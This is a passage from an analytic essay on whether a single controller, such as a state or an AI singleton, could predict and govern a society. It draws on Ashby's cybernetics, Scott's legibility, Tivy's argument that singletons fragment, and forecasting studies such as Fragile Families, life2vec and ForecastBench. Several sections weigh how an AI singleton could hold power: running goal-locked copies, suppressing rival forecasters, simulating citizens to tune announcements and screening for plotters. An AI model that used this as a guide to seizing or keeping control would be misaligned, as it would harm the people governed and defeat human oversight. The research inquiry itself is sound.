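Financial markets are the hardest case for a forecaster, because many traders earn their living by exploiting patterns. Suppose a share always rises by 1% on Fridays. Traders who notice will buy it on Thursday, which raises Thursday's price and shrinks Friday's gain. They stop when the remaining gain no longer covers the cost of trading.

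However, traders don't remove every predictable pattern. In *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) explains that some patterns survive because they are too small, slow or risky to exploit on a large scale. Traders can also forecast how much prices will swing even when they cannot forecast the direction. And if nobody could predict anything, nobody would pay to gather information, so prices would stop reflecting it. A controller could tolerate being unable to predict share prices, since it can tax or close a market without doing so.

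### Secrecy, rivals and the cost of defiance

A controller can avoid many of these reactions by keeping its forecasts secret. MacKay's deterministic chooser can falsify only a forecast that she hears. But a secret forecast still affects people once somebody acts on it. If the bank's private estimate leads it to charge a borrower more interest, she becomes more likely to default. Actions also reveal forecasts. If police vans fill one square, protesters can work out where the police expect them. Secrecy suits a single surprise better than a policy that people live under for years. Over those years, people also learn how the government describes them, as Giddens observed.

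Rival forecasters weaken each other's influence. Morgenstern already distinguished a monopoly forecast from several competing ones. If half a town's drivers use a different traffic service, each service moves fewer cars. In Hardt and colleagues' simple market model, firms have the most performative power when they have no competitors, and tailoring predictions to each person increases it further. Two firms with interchangeable services have none in the model, because users of either can switch to the other without losing anything. Real services are seldom interchangeable, so competition would usually weaken this power without removing it. A singleton would face no rival at the top, and if it also suppressed independent forecasters below it, people would have only its predictions to act on.

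The controller can also discourage defiance. In the models of applicants who adapt to a bank, people change their behaviour only if they gain more from it than they lose by it. A bank that looks at ten years of steady income instead of the number of credit cards is harder to fool. A state can go further and punish people who leave the approved route, which makes its forecasts more accurate.

Suppose 50 of a town's 1,000 drivers are like the contrary mayor, and each does the opposite of what the traffic office predicts she will do. The office can still publish a correct total for the bridge, because it knows how each driver will react to her forecast. It can even direct these drivers, by telling those it wants on the bridge that they will take the ring road. Only drivers who choose at random can't be predicted or directed this way, and they have little effect on the total because their choices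 largely cancel out. The total is all the office needs to keep the bridge clear. But a ruler who wants to know whether the commander of his guard will stay loyal has to predict one person's choice, so he can't rely on an average.

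## Whether a controller must be as complex as society, and could then stay single

One traffic signal can keep a bridge clear, but a controller that tried to decide everything in a society might need a different response for almost everything that could happen there. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who worked in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, proved a law about how many responses a regulator needs. The law seems to imply that a controller must be about as complex as the society it controls. A controller that complex would have many parts, and they might not keep acting as a single controller.

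### How many responses a regulator needs

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes regulation as a kind of game. A disturbance occurs, then the regulator picks a response, and a table gives the outcome of each pair of disturbance and response. Suppose the disturbance is the weather, which would leave an unheated room at one of eight temperatures. The regulator is a heater with two settings, off and on, and turning it on warms the room by four degrees.

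| Weather | Heater off | Heater on | Best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11°C | 15°C | on | 15°C |
| 2 | 12°C | 16°C | on | 16°C |
| 3 | 13°C | 17°C | on | 17°C |
| 4 | 14°C | 18°C | on | 18°C |
| 5 | 15°C | 19°C | off | 15°C |
| 6 | 16°C | 20°C | off | 16°C |
| 7 | 17°C | 21°C | off | 17°C |
| 8 | 18°C | 22°C | off | 18°C |

The heater cuts eight possible temperatures to four, and no other way of using it would leave fewer. No temperature appears twice in the "off" column or twice in the "on" column, so each setting can produce a given temperature in only one kind of weather. With two settings, at most two kinds of weather can result in the same temperature, so eight kinds of weather must result in at least four temperatures.

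In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. A heater that could add zero, two, four or six degrees would get the number down to two, and it would take eight settings to hold the room at a single temperature. Ashby preferred to count in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

Eight possible disturbances amount to three bits of variety and two possible responses to one bit, so at least two bits, or four outcomes, remain. Ashby called this limit the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "only variety can destroy variety". No invention can break it, because it is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table. He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot.

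### When a few responses are enough

The law applies only when, for any fixed response by the regulator, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so that no outcome appears twice in a column. Many real systems don't meet this condition. If the room had thicker walls, two kinds of weather might leave it at the same temperature, and two settings could then reduce the eight kinds of weather to two temperatures. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls from r/c to r/(kc). *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this effect buffering.

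In the extreme case of the town's traffic signal, the controller needs only one response, because admitting forty cars a minute makes nearly all the differences between drivers irrelevant to her goal.

The number of responses a controller needs also depends on how many outcomes it will accept. Someone comfortable anywhere between 15°C and 18°C can manage with the two-setting heater. Ashby called lowering one's standards a "somewhat trivial" way to make regulation possible, but it matters a great deal for a political controller. Ashby's law is a serious obstacle for a ruler who wants to choose the whole pattern of jobs, marriages and meals, because he accepts only one pattern, while a ruler who only wants to stay in power can accept almost any.

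Disturbances may also vary less than they seem to. A protest could start in any of a thousand squares, but if protesters always gather near a ministry, the police need to watch only a few. Ashby thought that if a regulator's capacity was too small and could not be increased, it could succeed only by finding such a pattern.

Large systems also tend to consist of parts that affect one another only a little. Ashby pointed out that turning a page does not change the lights or make the clock run faster. A controller can therefore deal with many parts of a society separately. It can also search a large population quickly if it can ask about groups. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions can identify one person among everyone on earth, provided each answer halves the number of people left.

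Ashby applied his law to dictators. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, which was commonly called total, amounted as regulation to "just 1 man-power, and no more". That may be right about the decisions one man can make himself, but Ashby explains in a later chapter of the same book how a regulator can get round this limit by building another regulator. Suppose a water bath needs a hundred corrections a day, each a choice between warming and cooling, or 36,500 choices a year. If someone designs a thermostat by making the equivalent of a thousand such choices, he gets about 36 correct choices in that year for each one he made.

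A dictator does something similar when he appoints officials who appoint other officials. His government can then respond to far more than he could alone, but the extra capacity comes from people who may not want what he wants. An AI might instead add capacity by running more copies of itself.

### Whether a good regulator must contain a model

Ashby later seemed to require even more of a controller. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that regulating a system well requires a model of it. If they had succeeded, a controller might need a model of its whole society, including itself.

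They count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as the possible outcomes become more numerous and more evenly likely. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of weather. In two of them, a heater always brings the room to 18°C. In the third, it chooses at random between settings that give 18°C and 22°C. The room is at 18°C five times in six, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the heater always chose the setting that gives 18°C, the entropy would be zero.

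The proof generalises this example. A regulator that gets two different results in the same situation can always lower the entropy by always producing the result that is already more common overall. If two responses have the same result, choosing between them at random does no harm, but Conant and Ashby call it unnecessarily complex. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds in the same way to the same state of the system, so R = h(S), where S is the state, R is the response and h is a fixed rule.

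This is much less than the title implies. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth rejects the claim if "making a model" has its usual meaning of working out a system's structure from information about it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the rule h may give the same response in every state. By that standard, a signal that always admits forty cars a minute is a model of the town's traffic, although it contains no information about any driver.

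A predictable outcome is also not always a good one. A reader of Wentworth's post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish, where attempts to clean them only sometimes work. A regulator gets the most predictable result by doing nothing, because the streets are then always filthy.

Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance before it has done any harm. If someone blows icy air past a cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because the cow's skin has already sensed the cold. An ordinary thermostat reacts only once the room is too cold. One reader who discussed the *Straightforward Explanation* argued that the theorem therefore does not cover thermostats, while others thought it could if they treated each moment separately. Conant and Ashby considered reacting to errors an inferior method because some error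 always remains, but a controller can often tolerate small errors.

Later theorems come closer to the claim in the original title. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can keep itself and its surroundings within a set of acceptable states indefinitely. It proves that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as new information comes in. But these beliefs may be trivial, and another observer might attribute different ones to the same agent.

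Wentworth's repaired theorem gives a better reason to expect a controller to have a real model of what it controls. His regulator has to store information before it learns which of many problems it will face. Suppose a controller learns each morning which of the town's streets she must keep clear that day. She has to know something about all of them, whereas a controller responsible only for the bridge does not. So the amount a controller must know grows with the number of different things it may want to do.

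### Sorting things more complex than the sorter

Hayek made a similar claim about complexity in *The Sensory Order* (1952), his book on how the brain produces the mind. He began the book as a student in 1920, and Oliva (2015), in *The Road to Servomechanisms*, finds that ideas from cybernetics were central to the finished version. Hayek thought that the brain works by classifying, and that two events seem alike to us if they set off the same further activity among our nerve cells.

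According to Lewis, in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, Hayek argued that anything that classifies must have a more complex structure than the things it classifies. Suppose a machine sorts letters by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the address is handwritten. It needs a place for each of the 1,024 possible combinations, although each letter has only one. To classify itself completely, the machine would have to be more complex than it is. Hayek concluded that people will never be able to explain their own minds fully in physical terms and will always need words like "belief" and "purpose".

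Hayek was writing about minds, but his argument also applies to a controller that is part of its society. Like Breuer's theorem, it implies that such a controller cannot have a complete knowledge advantage. It does not show that a controller must be more complex than whatever it manages, because most sorting ignores nearly everything about the things sorted. A bathroom scale can sort people by whether they weigh more than eighty kilograms, although people are far more complex than the scale.

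### Making society simpler

A controller with too few responses can also reduce the number of things it must respond to. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott describes how governments did this by standardising weights and measures, registering their populations and mapping who owned which land. He calls the result legibility, meaning that central officials can read the society from their records.

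Such records can change what they describe. Suppose the families of a village share a meadow by a custom that depends on the season and on who has the most cattle. A tax map has room for only one owner, so the surveyor writes down one name. Once the courts enforce the map, that person becomes the owner, and the village comes to match a map that at first described it poorly.

Scott compares this with beekeeping. In old straw hives, the arrangement of honey and young bees differed from hive to hive, and a beekeeper often destroyed the colony to get the honey. Modern hives have a barrier that keeps the queen out of the upper frames, so those frames contain only honey. The beekeeper can inspect the colony, lift out a frame and leave enough food for the winter. He understands bees better than his predecessors did but needs to know less about each hive.

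Scott's main example is the scientific forestry that began in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Early modern rulers had seen their forests mainly as a source of money, and Scott says, exaggerating slightly, that they reduced a forest to the value of the timber it could yield each year. That number left out most of the forest's plants and animals, as well as what local people took from the trees, including leaves for fodder and thatch, twigs for kindling, bark for medicines and sap for resin.

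Foresters then made real forests more like the one in their accounts. They cleared undergrowth and dead wood and planted Norway spruce in rows, because it was hardy, grew fast and gave good timber. Rows of one species were much easier to count, fell and sell than a mixed forest, and the first crop grew well.

The first crop of spruce grew well partly because the old forest had left rich soil behind. Without undergrowth to replenish the soil, later crops did worse. Insects that fed on spruce now had a whole forest of it, and the woodpeckers that might have eaten them had lost the hollow trees where they nested. Storms could knock over whole rows of trees. Since a spruce takes decades to reach full size, the foresters who made these changes saw mostly the benefits.

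In Ashby's terms, the foresters had reduced the forest's variety but also removed much of its buffering. Woodpeckers and undergrowth had dealt with many disturbances before foresters needed to notice them. Without them, the foresters had to handle pests and poor soil themselves. A controller that simplifies a society may likewise remove neighbours, clubs and local customs that had solved problems without its knowledge.

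In a work-to-rule strike, workers do exactly what the rules require and nothing more. Scott observes that this can almost halt production, because every workplace relies on improvisations that nobody has written down. He thinks that official plans depend on informal practices that the plans cannot create.

This is a strong reason to expect a simplified society to work badly, but weaker evidence that its controller would lose power. The rulers still owned the forests after the later crops disappointed, and they could learn from the damage and plant mixed woods again. Scott regards simplification as an ordinary tool of government that helps with public health and poor relief as well as with oppression. He argues that it led to the worst disasters only when combined with overconfidence in scientific planning, an authoritarian state and a population too weak to resist. A single controller with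 a decisive advantage would already meet the last two conditions, so it would depend heavily on its own caution to avoid such disasters.

### Whether a controller that large would divide

Ashby's other remedy is to make the regulator bigger. Wolf Tivy argues in the Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons* that a controller that grew large enough to run the world would stop being a single controller. He thinks Bostrom's singleton would break up into factions even if nobody outside could challenge it.

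A large controller needs specialised parts, such as armies, intelligence agencies and industries. Tivy thinks these parts will want different things in practice even if they agree about ultimate values. For example, an army and a health service may both want the country to flourish but still compete for the same money.

Some disagreements also concern plans that nobody can compare on paper. Tivy asks whether a future civilisation should rely on something like today's heavy industry or on microscopic machines that copy themselves. To find out, somebody would have to build both on a huge scale. The two projects would then compete for land and resources, and each project's managers would have a reason to defend it whether or not it was working.

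Rivals often put such quarrels aside when they face a common enemy. A controller that had defeated every rival would have no outside enemy, so Tivy expects its parts to compete for independence and sometimes go to war. But if the people it ruled wanted to be rid of it, the threat they posed might hold its parts together for a long time.

Tivy's last reason comes from mathematical logic. Researchers had hoped to design AI systems that could read each other's code and prove that they would cooperate. Tivy says that results such as Löb's theorem got in the way. By this theorem, a system of reasoning that can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove false ones too. So an AI cannot show in this simple way that a successor using the same rules of proof will reach only true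 conclusions.

But the theorem limits what an AI can prove about itself, not how reliably it behaves. In one simple case, it even helps two programs cooperate. Suppose each program cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. Both programs can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both will. By Löb's theorem, they can then prove that both cooperate, so both do, if they have enough time to find the proof. People also cooperate without such proofs, by checking each other's work and punishing cheats.

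Tivy first writes that "we entirely lack any evidence" that a mind or a state can fully unify itself. He later says that stable values and identity are "just impossible", a claim that needs much more support. All the minds and states he compares came from evolution or human politics, so they tell us little about what someone could build on purpose. The theorems rule out only certain kinds of proof.

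Tivy also requires more unity than a singleton needs. Government departments argue about the budget every year, but the country still has one government. Bostrom's definition covers a democratic world republic, whose members would presumably disagree about a great deal. A singleton would end only if some part of it could successfully defy the highest authority. Tivy gives reasons why this might happen but doesn't show that it must.

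### Copies with the same goals

Officials have their own careers and families, and they often misreport to their superiors. Copies of one AI might avoid much of this. They could start with the same goals and memories, and pass on what they learned without putting it into words. The controller could compare any copy with a stored original and replace it if its goals had changed. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost indefinitely, and to build institutions that competently pursued them.

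Copies with identical code can still have conflicting aims. Suppose two copies run in different data centres, each has the goal of keeping its own centre on, and there is only enough electricity for one. Their goals have the same wording but require opposite outcomes. If the goal were instead to keep as many centres on as possible, either centre could close, and the copies could choose which by tossing a coin. So a designer who wants copies to cooperate has to give them goals that do not refer to the copy itself.

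Even such copies would learn different things. One might spend years managing droughts while another managed floods, and they could then disagree about where to build the next reservoir. If the controller had divided the work because no single copy could take it all in, the copies could not share everything they knew. But they could let a third copy decide, since each would expect it to judge by the same standards. Two officials who might lose their jobs would find this harder to accept.

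Disagreements about what a goal means would be harder to resolve. Tivy points out that changes in the world can make a value unclear, and he thinks this has happened to the American idea of liberty. Two copies ordered to protect "people" might come to disagree about whether a simulated person counts. They could consult the stored original, but it might not contain an answer to a question that had never come up when its designers made it.

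Copies also share their weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool all of them. The controller could protect itself by giving its copies different skills and ways of thinking. They could still share one goal, because Ashby's law requires variety in responses, not in aims. A chess player, for example, has many possible moves but only one goal. However, nobody has shown that designers can make AI systems think very differently without also giving some of them different goals.

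AI developers put large teams of agents to work on single problems, such as finding a mathematical proof. This is good evidence that many copies can divide up a long task and combine their results. But somebody else has chosen the goal, and a proof checker can verify whether they have reached it. The agents do not have to decide whether a proof is worth more than a hospital, and none of them runs a region that would lose money if the others got their way. A more informative test would put copies in charge of competing projects for several years, without enough money to fund every project, and check whether they still reported honestly to one another.

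## How well lives and events can be predicted from data

A controller that ran many copies of itself could keep a detailed file on everyone it governed. Social scientists have tested how well such files can be used to predict what people will do next, and in the best-known test the forecasters did poorly.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. Its researchers interviewed parents, teachers and the children, tested the children's vocabulary and visited their homes. In 2017, before outsiders could see the results for age 15, the organisers turned the study into a contest. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest.

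Each team received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. It also received the age-15 results for half of the families, and had to predict them for the rest. There were six outcomes:

- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- whether the family suffered material hardship
- whether a landlord evicted the family
- whether the child's main caregiver lost a job
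- whether the caregiver took part in job training

The organisers scored the teams by R², which is 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every child and 1 for perfect predictions. The best of 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² counts squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average.

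The organisers also built a simple benchmark with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome, taken when the child was 9. The best teams used thousands of variables and modern machine learning but did only slightly better than this benchmark, and many teams did worse.

A model with an R² of 0.05 can still be somewhat useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that R² is hard to compare between common and rare events, and *The InterModel Vigorish* gives the share of families evicted as 6%. Suppose a model divides 1,000 families with that eviction rate into a high-risk group of 100, of whom 22 are evicted, and a low-risk group of 900, of whom 38 are. If it uses each group's rate as the forecast for every family in it, its R² is about 0.05. A charity with money to help 100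 families could use the model to reach 22 of the 60 families facing eviction, instead of the six it could expect to reach by choosing at random. It would still miss the other 38, so the model would not be enough for someone who had to prevent every eviction.

The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. They mostly mispredicted the same families, especially those whose children had unusually high or low grades. This suggests that better methods would not have helped much with these data. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing some important variables.

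### What the data left out

To find out what had gone wrong, some of the organisers held 114 interviews with members of 40 of the families (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the winning model predicted. The main interviewer did not know which children these were, to avoid looking for explanations that fitted the results.

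One girl, Bella (a pseudonym), had a happy childhood until after the last survey at age 9. Then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. No survey answer from her first nine years could have recorded this. For another child, Lola, the model predicted grades of 3.04 out of 4, but she had 3.75. Her mother had been involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and the survey had not asked about neighbours like that. A third child, Hennessey, answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the worst answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted grades of 2.71, and she got 1.25.

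Lundberg and colleagues divide the error in such predictions into two parts. Suppose a thousand children gave identical answers to every question in the survey. Half of them later have grades of 2 and half have grades of 4. A model can't tell them apart, so its best prediction for each is the average, 3, and its squared error is 1. This is the *irreducible error*, because no better use of the same answers would lower it. If the model has learned the wrong average and predicts 3.2, the squared error rises to 1.04. The extra 0.04 is the *learning error*. In general,

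average squared error = variation among people with identical data + squared error in the predicted average.

Records of more children reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Asking more questions about each child can reduce the irreducible error by separating children who used to look identical, but the model then has to learn about many more kinds of children. Even if an expert narrowed the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and considered only single variables and pairs, the model would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from the roughly 2,100 children's grades the contest provided. A state that recorded everybody would have far more cases, but its population is still limited, and each extra detail leaves fewer people who look alike in the data.

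Unlike the contestants, a controller could also use feedback to correct problems after they appear. Charles, another of the children, had one bad term when he attended his online school from the basement and played video games. His mother had not predicted this, but she noticed his results and told him "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered. This approach does not work for irreversible events such as the death of Bella's father.

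### Why nobody can show that the limit has been reached

Lundberg and colleagues call an error irreducible when it is irreducible *for a given task*, meaning a fixed set of questions and a fixed outcome. It is easy to read the word as a claim about life itself. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to this. They separate the error that would disappear with better knowledge, called *epistemic*, from the error due to pure chance, called *aleatoric*:

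error = mismeasured inputs + mismeasured outcome + wrong model + chance.

If somebody had chosen and measured all the relevant facts perfectly and knew exactly how the outcome depended on them, only the last term would remain. Lola's neighbour belongs under the first term, because a survey could have asked about her. Even the death of Bella's father might belong there, if his medical records held a warning.

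Nobody can measure the chance term by itself. Suppose researchers keep adding data about a group of children, and the accuracy score for their predictions stops rising at 0.4. The rest may be chance, or it may depend on something nobody has thought to record, and the results would look the same either way. A later study can prove that an earlier one had not reached the limit by making better predictions, but no study can prove that it has reached the limit, because it would have to rule out that any other data could improve its predictions.

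New kinds of useful data do turn up, including some that few people would have expected to predict someone's future, such as school essays. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, researchers gave language models essays that British people born in 1958 had written as children. The models predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better.

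The low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge are therefore poor evidence that people are unpredictable in principle. But Yan and Rahal's argument gives no reason to expect the remaining error to be small. They accept that some data may be impossible to collect, and that the chance term may be large and varies with the question. For example, it is easier to predict how somebody will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and easier to predict whether she will have a child than when she will have one.

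### Denmark's records and Germany's life stories

The Danish state records people's jobs, income, addresses and hospital visits to the day, which is close to what a controller would want. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) used these records to train a model called life2vec. They turned each entry into a short sentence in an artificial language, giving, for example, a person's industry, town, income and position. Each life became a long text, and the model learned from millions of these texts much as a language model learns from ordinary ones.

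Researchers gave the life2vec model records from 2008 to 2015 for people aged 35 to 65 and used it to predict who would survive the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, 11% better than the other methods they tried, which included an insurer's life tables and simpler neural networks. They concluded that accurate individual predictions "are indeed possible" when the data are detailed enough.

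News reports preferred another figure, life2vec's 78.8% accuracy. That was measured on a test group in which half the people had died, whereas more than 95% of Danes that age survive four years. Suppose 300 out of 10,000 people will die, and the model is right 79% of the time both for them and for everyone else. It will correctly flag 237 of the 300 but will also flag 2,037 people who will live, so only about one in ten of those it flags will die. A cautious user could flag fewer people but would then miss more of the deaths.

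In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, Salganik says it is hard to determine exactly how well life2vec works in practice. Guessing that everybody will survive is already quite accurate, though the study found that life2vec did significantly better. Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher, said she "would not quit my job and go to the Bahamas" because of its prediction. In an earlier version of the paper, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) looked at five people who died although the model had ranked them among the least likely to die. Two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack. *Individual-Level Mortality Predictions* (2026), from Germany's Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (MPIDR), found that machine learning did not significantly improve predictions of individual lifespans over conventional statistics.

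*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used data from far fewer people, about 65,000 members of a German household survey. To compensate, it started with a language model that already contained general knowledge, such as the fact that an apprenticeship often leads to a vocational certificate. Given each person's history up to a random point, the model predicted the next event, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis, and the age at which it would happen.

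| | LifeSentence | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Right event | 61.6% | 58.2% |
| Right event and right age | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Death, when death came next | 29.8% | 10.3% |

The language model's advantage is mostly in predicting when events happen. It is still wrong about the event or the age nearly two times in three, and it does worst for people in their twenties, when most changes happen. When it fails to predict a death, it nearly always predicts an illness instead.

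When Liu and colleagues had the model generate whole futures for many people, the ages at which the simulated people married, had children and died closely matched the real ones. The simulations also reproduced the lower pay of women and of mothers. Such a model could help a planner decide how many school places a city will need, even though its predictions about individual parents are often wrong.

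### How AI compares with expert forecasters

Controllers also need to forecast events, such as wars, elections and price rises. AI has improved very quickly at this. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Part of the test uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

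GPT-4.5 was the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, scoring 0.101 against superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). A forecaster who was equally sure of every answer, and right as often as she expected, would get these scores if she were right about 89% and 91% of the time. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, but reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this had probably happened by July. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were by then statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's also ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events.

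Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with forecasts people made two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the old human forecasts as a weakness and planned to collect new ones.

A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem, because people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that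 language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), which reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest.

Live contests like these are better evidence than tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that in such tests a system may have come across the answer in its training data or in a search.

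Market prices are harder to beat than any single expert because they combine what many traders know, as Hayek said of the price of tin. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current price on market questions, so they could match the market by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than the price. None had reliably beaten it once Dominus allowed for how many would do so by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also did worse than the consensus on heavily traded markets, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone. AI forecasts therefore already add some information to market prices, but they can't yet replace them. A controller that closed the markets would lose forecasts at least as good as its own.

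These contests cover events weeks or months ahead. ForecastBench began in 2024, so it can't yet measure how well anyone forecasts a decade ahead, and chaos may make some distant events impossible for anyone to predict. The contests also supply the questions, so someone has already thought to ask whether, say, a government will fall, and the answer must eventually become public. A plot that only six people know about won't be among those questions. A controller could generate millions of questions itself, but it would still need some sign of the plot to give the right one a high probability.

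### Simulated people

A controller might build a model of each of its subjects and ask it questions. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, told it to answer a long social survey as that person would, and compared its answers with the person's. The models chose the same answer about 69% of the time. When the people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers only about 81% of the time. The models therefore matched people's original answers about 85% as often as the people themselves did.

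A long conversation reveals much more about somebody's character than official records do. Savcisens and colleagues used life2vec to predict how 9,794 Danes had answered personality questions, such as whether they often speak on behalf of a group. Life2vec did better than guessing on the four questions they tested, but was significantly better than a simpler network on only two.

Language models can also predict how a whole population will react to something new. Luke Hewitt and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), collected 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message, others don't, and researchers compare their opinions. Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer the way many different Americans would, with and without the message. The differences between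 its two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the real differences. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which the model could not have read about.

Both studies used models that are now old, so current ones may well do better. Hewitt's result is more useful to a controller, which could test a thousand versions of an announcement on simulated citizens and publish the one they resisted least. A high correlation mainly shows that the model can distinguish strong messages from weak ones, but that is enough for choosing between them. Park's simulations would help less against an opponent, because his volunteers had little reason to mislead the interviewer. A dissident who knows the state will use her answers to simulate her can lie or say very little.

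### Crowds and single opponents

Errors in predicting individuals tend to cancel out across a large group. If a million people each toss a coin to decide whether to travel on a holiday, the number of travellers will be within 1,000 of half a million about 95% of the time, which is close enough to plan train services. Lundberg and colleagues also note that researchers can estimate a group's average well even if its members vary greatly.

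This works only if people's errors are independent. A storm warning may keep 200,000 of the travellers at home together, and a recession can raise everybody's risk of losing a job at once. Forecasting a population therefore requires forecasting these shared shocks, and the AI systems that match superforecasters over a few months would help. Most of what governments do, such as collecting taxes, setting interest rates and building hospitals, depends on averages.

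Averages do not help a ruler judge the commander of his guard, and the commander's own record may not help much either. Suppose he has obeyed every order for ten years. He may be loyal, or he may have obeyed only because a coup would have failed. Both explanations fit his record, but they lead to opposite predictions about what he will do if half the army deserts.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a result of this kind about AI agents. It assumes that an agent knows what its actions lead to in familiar surroundings and always picks the one it thinks best. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and an observer wants to predict its choice for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of how the AI thinks fit everything it has done but predict opposite choices for these patients.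 In other cases an observer can at least rule out some actions, and this is easier if the new conditions often occurred in the past. Real people are less consistent than these ideal agents, so their records are presumably an even weaker guide to what they will do in new conditions. The controller could test the commander by having somebody invite him to join a fake conspiracy, but a careful plotter would expect such a test.

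Plotters are also rare, so even a very good test would be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a country of ten million with 100 plotters, a test that is right about 99% of plotters and 99% of everybody else would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. No test in this section comes near that accuracy, and a controller would have few past plotters to learn from. Such evidence would not justify arrests, but a ruthless government might still find it very useful, since watching 100,000 people is much easier than watching ten million.

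The test would still miss one plotter, and how much that matters depends on what he can do alone. A controller can reduce the danger without better prediction, for example by dividing the guard among several commanders so that none has enough soldiers to seize the palace.

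## What central planners and surveillance states have managed to know

Most people in these forecasting studies had little reason to mislead the researchers, but a ruler gets much of his information from people whose pay, career or safety depends on what they tell him. Planned economies and police states are therefore better evidence of what a controller can learn when its subjects have something to hide, and of how much power it can hold without learning it.

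### How Soviet managers met their quotas on paper

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set the priorities of the Soviet economy. Planners turned these priorities into output quotas for ministries and regions, which divided the quotas among factories and farms. Each manager reported how much of his quota he had met, and planners relied on these reports to set the next quotas.

A manager who admitted that he could produce more risked getting a higher quota, so he had a reason to hide spare capacity. According to research reviewed in *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), missing a month's quota by one percentage point could cost a factory director a bonus worth 20 to 50% of his basic salary.

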